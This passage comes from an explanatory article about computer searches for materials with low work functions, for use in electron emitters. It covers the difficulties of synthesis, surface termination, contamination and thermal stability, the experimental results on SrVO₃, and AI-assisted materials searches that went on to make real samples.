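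Scandate cathodes also contain scandium oxide. *Understanding and controlling the work function of perovskite oxides* (2016) attributes their low work function to a combination of the barium–oxygen dipole and extra electrons in the scandium oxide. Researchers have reported effective work functions of around 1.5 eV and lower, but have had trouble making scandate cathodes that emit evenly and perform consistently from batch to batch.

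Lanthanum hexaboride needs no coating. Sheikh and colleagues give its effective work function as about 2.7 eV, slightly higher than the 2.5 eV in other sources. It has to run at 1,400 to 1,550 °C, where its surface evaporates, so a cathode typically lasts only a few thousand hours.

The Richardson equation, with the standard prefactor, gives the temperature at which each surface would emit 10 A/cm²:

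| Surface | Work function (eV) | Temperature for 10 A/cm² |
|---|---|---|
| Tungsten | 4.5 | 2,570 °C |
| Lanthanum hexaboride | 2.7 | 1,520 °C |
| B-type dispenser cathode | 2.1 | 1,160 °C |
| M-type dispenser cathode | 1.8 | 975 °C |
| La₆NdS₈ (calculated) | 1.50 | 790 °C |
| Rb₂CdIn₄Au₃ (calculated) | 1.28 | 650 °C |

Most of the 209 low surfaces have work functions between 1.68 and 2.0 eV, so they would emit electrons about as well as a dispenser cathode. Their main advantage would have to be that they need no supply of barium. The 2016 paper made the same argument for SrVO₃, that a material with a low work function of its own would simplify devices and make them last longer.

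### Making the compound

The databases do not include recipes for making the compounds. In *Some assembly required, with machine learning* (Shaffer, 2026), the chemist Zhiling Zheng of Washington University in St. Louis says that AI is already powerful at predicting structures, but that most bench chemists "are more interested in making the materials themselves". Zheng and a colleague, Christopher Cooper, want to train models on the synthesis instructions scattered through journals, textbooks and footnotes.

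The company Discovered Materials has tried to measure the gap between materials that pass calculations and materials that could be made. In its *Material Discovery Bench*, seven large language models searched for insulators that conduct heat well enough for use in stacked computer chips. The models found between 1.3 and 4 new materials per run that passed the calculations, but across all seven models the company counted only one material with a plausible synthesis route.

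Even a fairly easy compound takes several steps to make. To make SrVO₃, Sheikh and colleagues dissolved strontium and vanadium salts in water with citric acid, dried the solution to a gel and baked it at 600 °C for 12 hours. They then heated the powder at 1,050 °C for 10 hours in hydrogen and argon, pressed it into pellets and heated those at 1,350 °C for another 10 hours. For the last hour they used a gas richer in hydrogen, which left a crust of unwanted compounds that they scraped off with a knife.

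Rb₂CdIn₄Au₃ would need a different approach. Rubidium boils at 688 °C and cadmium at 767 °C, both below gold's melting point of 1,064 °C. Melting the elements together in an electric arc, as Di Gianluca and colleagues did with their 34 compounds, would boil off much of the rubidium and cadmium. Chemists usually seal such mixtures in a metal tube. Indium melts at 157 °C and dissolves gold, so a moderate temperature might be enough to make the compound.

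The lanthanide sulfides look easier to make, since chemists can already make LaS, but getting exactly the right compound is difficult. Four units of LaS and one of La₃S₄, another known compound, together contain metal and sulfur in the same proportions as La₆NdS₈. A furnace could therefore produce a mixture of LaS and La₃S₄, with a little neodymium in each, instead of the predicted crystal. The search's stability filter does not rule this out, because it also let through slightly unstable compounds.

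### Getting the right layer on top

The energy needed to split a crystal along a given plane is a first guide to which surfaces will appear. For a slab made of N repeating units, researchers calculate this cleavage energy as

E_cleave = (E_slab − N E_bulk)/(2A),

where E_slab is the energy of the slab, E_bulk the energy of one unit inside the crystal and A the area of one face. The 2 is there because splitting a crystal creates two faces. Schindler and colleagues used the cleavage energy to discard surfaces that would be too costly to create. Meng and colleagues describe no such step, so some of their 436 surfaces may be ones that a real crystal would rarely expose.

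This check would take little extra computation. The DFT calculations already gave the energy of each slab, so the main addition would be the energy of each crystal's interior, calculated with the same settings. The formula works only for slabs with a whole number of repeating units, and it averages over the top and bottom faces. Comparing terminations with different compositions also requires specifying the surroundings, because a rubidium-topped surface, for example, is more stable in rubidium vapour than in a vacuum.

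Rubidium could plausibly form the top layer, because its atoms bond weakly and leaving some of their bonds unmade takes little energy. But when a crystal splits along a layer of such atoms, about half of them often stay on each side. The search assumed a full layer, and half a layer would give a different dipole and a different work function.

Growing or cutting a large crystal with the right face is also slow, and most practical emitters are pressed powders or films that expose many facets at once. The tests on SrVO₃ described below show how much this mix of facets matters.

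### Keeping it clean

At a pressure of one millionth of a torr (about a billionth of an atmosphere), gas molecules hit a surface often enough to cover it with a single layer in one second, if they all stick. This takes a few billionths of a second in ordinary air and about 17 minutes at 10⁻⁹ torr, which is about the pressure at which Sheikh and colleagues ran their cathodes. Even a partial layer is enough to change the work function.

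Surfaces with low work functions are especially vulnerable to air because they give up electrons readily. Rubidium metal can catch fire in air, and lanthanum metal tarnishes quickly. The reaction produces a different surface from the one in the calculation, though it does not always raise the work function. Oxygen, for example, helps caesium coatings reach about 1 eV. High work functions usually fall in air. Clean gold has a work function above 5 eV, but this often drops to between 4.5 and 5 eV after exposure to air.

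Researchers usually remove contamination left by air by heating the crystal. In a later study of SrVO₃, they heated it to 1,300 °C for an hour in an ultra-high vacuum. LaS melts above 2,000 °C, so the lanthanide sulfides could probably withstand similar treatment, although it might change the proportions of metal and sulfur at the surface. The rubidium compounds could not withstand it, so an experimenter would have to split those crystals inside the vacuum chamber and measure them soon afterwards.

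### Keeping it intact when hot

An atom at a surface vibrates about 10¹³ times a second, and each vibration gives it a small chance of escaping. If it is bound with energy E, it stays for an average time of

τ = 10⁻¹³ s × exp(E/kT).

For a top atom to stay in place for 1,000 hours at the temperatures in the table above, its binding energy would have to be about 3.6 eV on Rb₂CdIn₄Au₃ and 4.1 eV on La₆NdS₈. Removing an atom from pure lanthanum takes about 4.5 eV, so the sulfide has a reasonable chance of meeting this requirement. Removing one from pure rubidium takes only about 0.9 eV. Rb₂CdIn₄Au₃ should hold rubidium more tightly than that, but even removing a single caesium atom from bare tungsten, where it is bound strongly for an alkali metal, takes only about 2.8 eV.

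Losing one layer doesn't necessarily ruin an emitter, because atoms from below can replace it. But the supply of atoms eventually runs out, as it does in a dispenser cathode.

The rubidium surfaces are therefore better suited to cooler uses. In a thermionic converter with its collector at 600 K, the collector's top atoms would need a binding energy of 2.3 eV to stay in place for 1,000 hours. A photocathode, which emits electrons when light hits it, can work at room temperature, where 1.2 eV would be enough.

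Contacts buried inside a solar cell or an LED avoid much of this. They stay fairly cool, the layer above keeps their atoms from evaporating, and a sealed device keeps out most air and water. The surface can still be contaminated during manufacture, before the next layer goes on. The compound is just as hard to make for a contact as for an emitter. Elements such as rubidium and lanthanum could also react with the neighbouring semiconductor or spread into it.

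### What happened with SrVO₃

SrVO₃ is a perovskite oxide that conducts electricity well. In the 2016 study, Ryan Jacobs, John Booske and Dane Morgan calculated a work function of 1.9 eV for its (001) facet with strontium and oxygen on top, and 2.3 eV for its (110) facet with strontium, vanadium and oxygen on top.

Pressed pellets did much worse. Sheikh and colleagues report that earlier experiments usually gave an effective work function of about 2.7 eV, with a few results near 2.3 eV. They also cite a measurement of about 2.65 eV for BaMoO₃, compared with values of 1.1 and 1.25 eV calculated in two separate searches.

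A pellet can have a high effective value even if the calculation is right, because the predicted surface may cover only a small part of it. If a fraction f of the pellet has a low work function Φ_low and the rest emits almost nothing, the Richardson equation gives

Φ_eff = Φ_low + kT ln(1/f).

At 1,400 K, patches with a work function of 2.1 eV that cover 1% of the surface give an effective value of 2.66 eV, close to the usual result for SrVO₃. For BaMoO₃ at the same temperature, a surface with a work function of 1.25 eV would have to cover only about one part in 110,000 of the area to match the measured value. Either the predicted surface was almost absent from those pellets, or its real work function is much higher than calculated, or something limited its electron emission.

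In *Direct evidence of low work function on SrVO3 cathode*, Sheikh, Lin and colleagues (2024) countered the electric fields of neighbouring patches by applying 20,000 volts across a gap of about 4 millimetres. This produced a field of 5 million volts per metre, about five times stronger than in the pellet tests. A field that strong should cancel most of the pull from neighbouring patches, while lowering the barrier by only about 0.08 eV through the Schottky effect.

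The team used a microscope that forms an image from the electrons a hot surface emits. A few small spots in a square 50 micrometres wide began to emit visibly at 750 °C, and more appeared as the temperature rose. Ultraviolet photoelectron spectroscopy gave a work function of 2.47 eV at 900 °C and 2.10 eV at 950 °C. The team considers 2.10 eV the lowest local value yet measured on a bulk conducting oxide that does not rely on added elements or a volatile coating.

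This is good evidence that SrVO₃ has surfaces with low work functions, but it is a weak test of the calculation. The researchers could not tell which facet or termination the bright spots had, and the predictions for two different surfaces were 1.9 and 2.3 eV, so almost any result near 2 eV would have counted as agreement. The work function also fell by 0.37 eV over just 50 °C. The team suspects that some areas acquired the right top layer only near 950 °C, but has not shown this directly.

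The 2023 experiments offer some support for the idea that heat can create the right surface. Sheikh and colleagues heated four pellets in a vacuum. Two of them began to emit significantly after about 100 hours, and the current levelled off after about 325 hours. Meanwhile, strontium and oxygen moved to the surface, and the share of strontium in a chemical state typical of surfaces rose from 10% to 58%. A pellet that never emitted had only 0.68 strontium atoms per vanadium atom at its surface, compared with 0.93 in the pellets before heating.

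The same movement may limit the cathode's life. Strontium seems to evaporate slowly from the enriched surface, and after the test the team used X-rays to find traces of a vanadium-rich compound. Emission did not decline in 400 hours, but the test ended when the filament of the halogen bulb heating the pellets broke. The test was far shorter than the few thousand hours that a hexaboride cathode lasts.

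Jacobs and Booske worked on all of these SrVO₃ studies and on the new search, so the group has the equipment and experience to test its own candidates.

### Searches that went on to the laboratory

Several materials searches reported in 2026 did end with a finished sample. *AI-driven literature mining speeds discovery of heat-stable lead-free dielectric materials* (2026) describes one by Kwanwoo Song, Ho Won Jang and colleagues at Seoul National University, who wanted a ceramic for capacitors that stores a lot of charge even when hot. Their software extracted 1,202 measurements from the text, tables and graphs of 448 papers, and they trained a model on these data and some known physics. The model narrowed about 150 million possible compositions to 37. The team made two of these, a reference ceramic with 1% or 2% tin added. Both stored charge well over a wide temperature range, and the measured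 curves closely followed the predictions.

The last step was easier than it would be for the work function search, for two reasons. The model had learned from measurements of real samples, so its predictions did not need correcting for the difference between DFT and experiment. The two ceramics were also small changes to a material the team could already make, so they were more likely to succeed than a new crystal, though less novel.

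The solar-cell search reported by 吴 and 王 ranked its candidates partly by ease of synthesis. The team, led by 蔡逢春 (Cai Fengchun), built the candidates from 24 of the 308 chemical fragments it had found in known carbazole compounds. Using all 308 could have given more than 90,000 molecules. The cells made with the three chosen molecules performed in nearly the order the scores predicted. This is only weak support for the scoring system, because three results can fall into the right order by chance one time in six. The best cell's 27.2% efficiency is stronger evidence that the search was useful.

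Other teams used similar methods. In *Data-Driven Design of Self-Assembled Monolayers for High-Efficiency Perovskite Solar Cells*, Song, Liu and colleagues (2026) also recombined fragments of known molecules and chose a new molecule they could make. It formed an ordered layer with a strong dipole on nickel oxide, and their best cell reached an efficiency of 26.21%. *AI streamlines search for new ceramics that generate electricity* (Dehnel and Lucas, 2026) reports that researchers at Penn State asked a language model for new ceramics that generate electricity under pressure. They assessed the suggestions themselves, then made a composite and built it into a device that harvests energy from vibrations.

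These problems are also easier. A capacitor ceramic stores charge throughout its volume, so it does not need a particular facet on top. The solar-cell molecules form a surface layer, but one end of each molecule binds to the electrode, which helps orient it correctly. For an electron emitter, the experimenter has to control the top layer of a crystal.

Meng and colleagues screened for stability, metallic behaviour and work function, but not for ease of synthesis or durability. They could still rank their 436 surfaces by cleavage energy, the risk of disorder, how tightly the top atoms are bound and how closely each compound resembles one that chemists have already made. Among the ten surfaces with the lowest work functions, this ranking would probably favour the lanthanum sulfides over the rubidium compounds for hot cathodes, even though a rubidium compound has the lowest calculated value.
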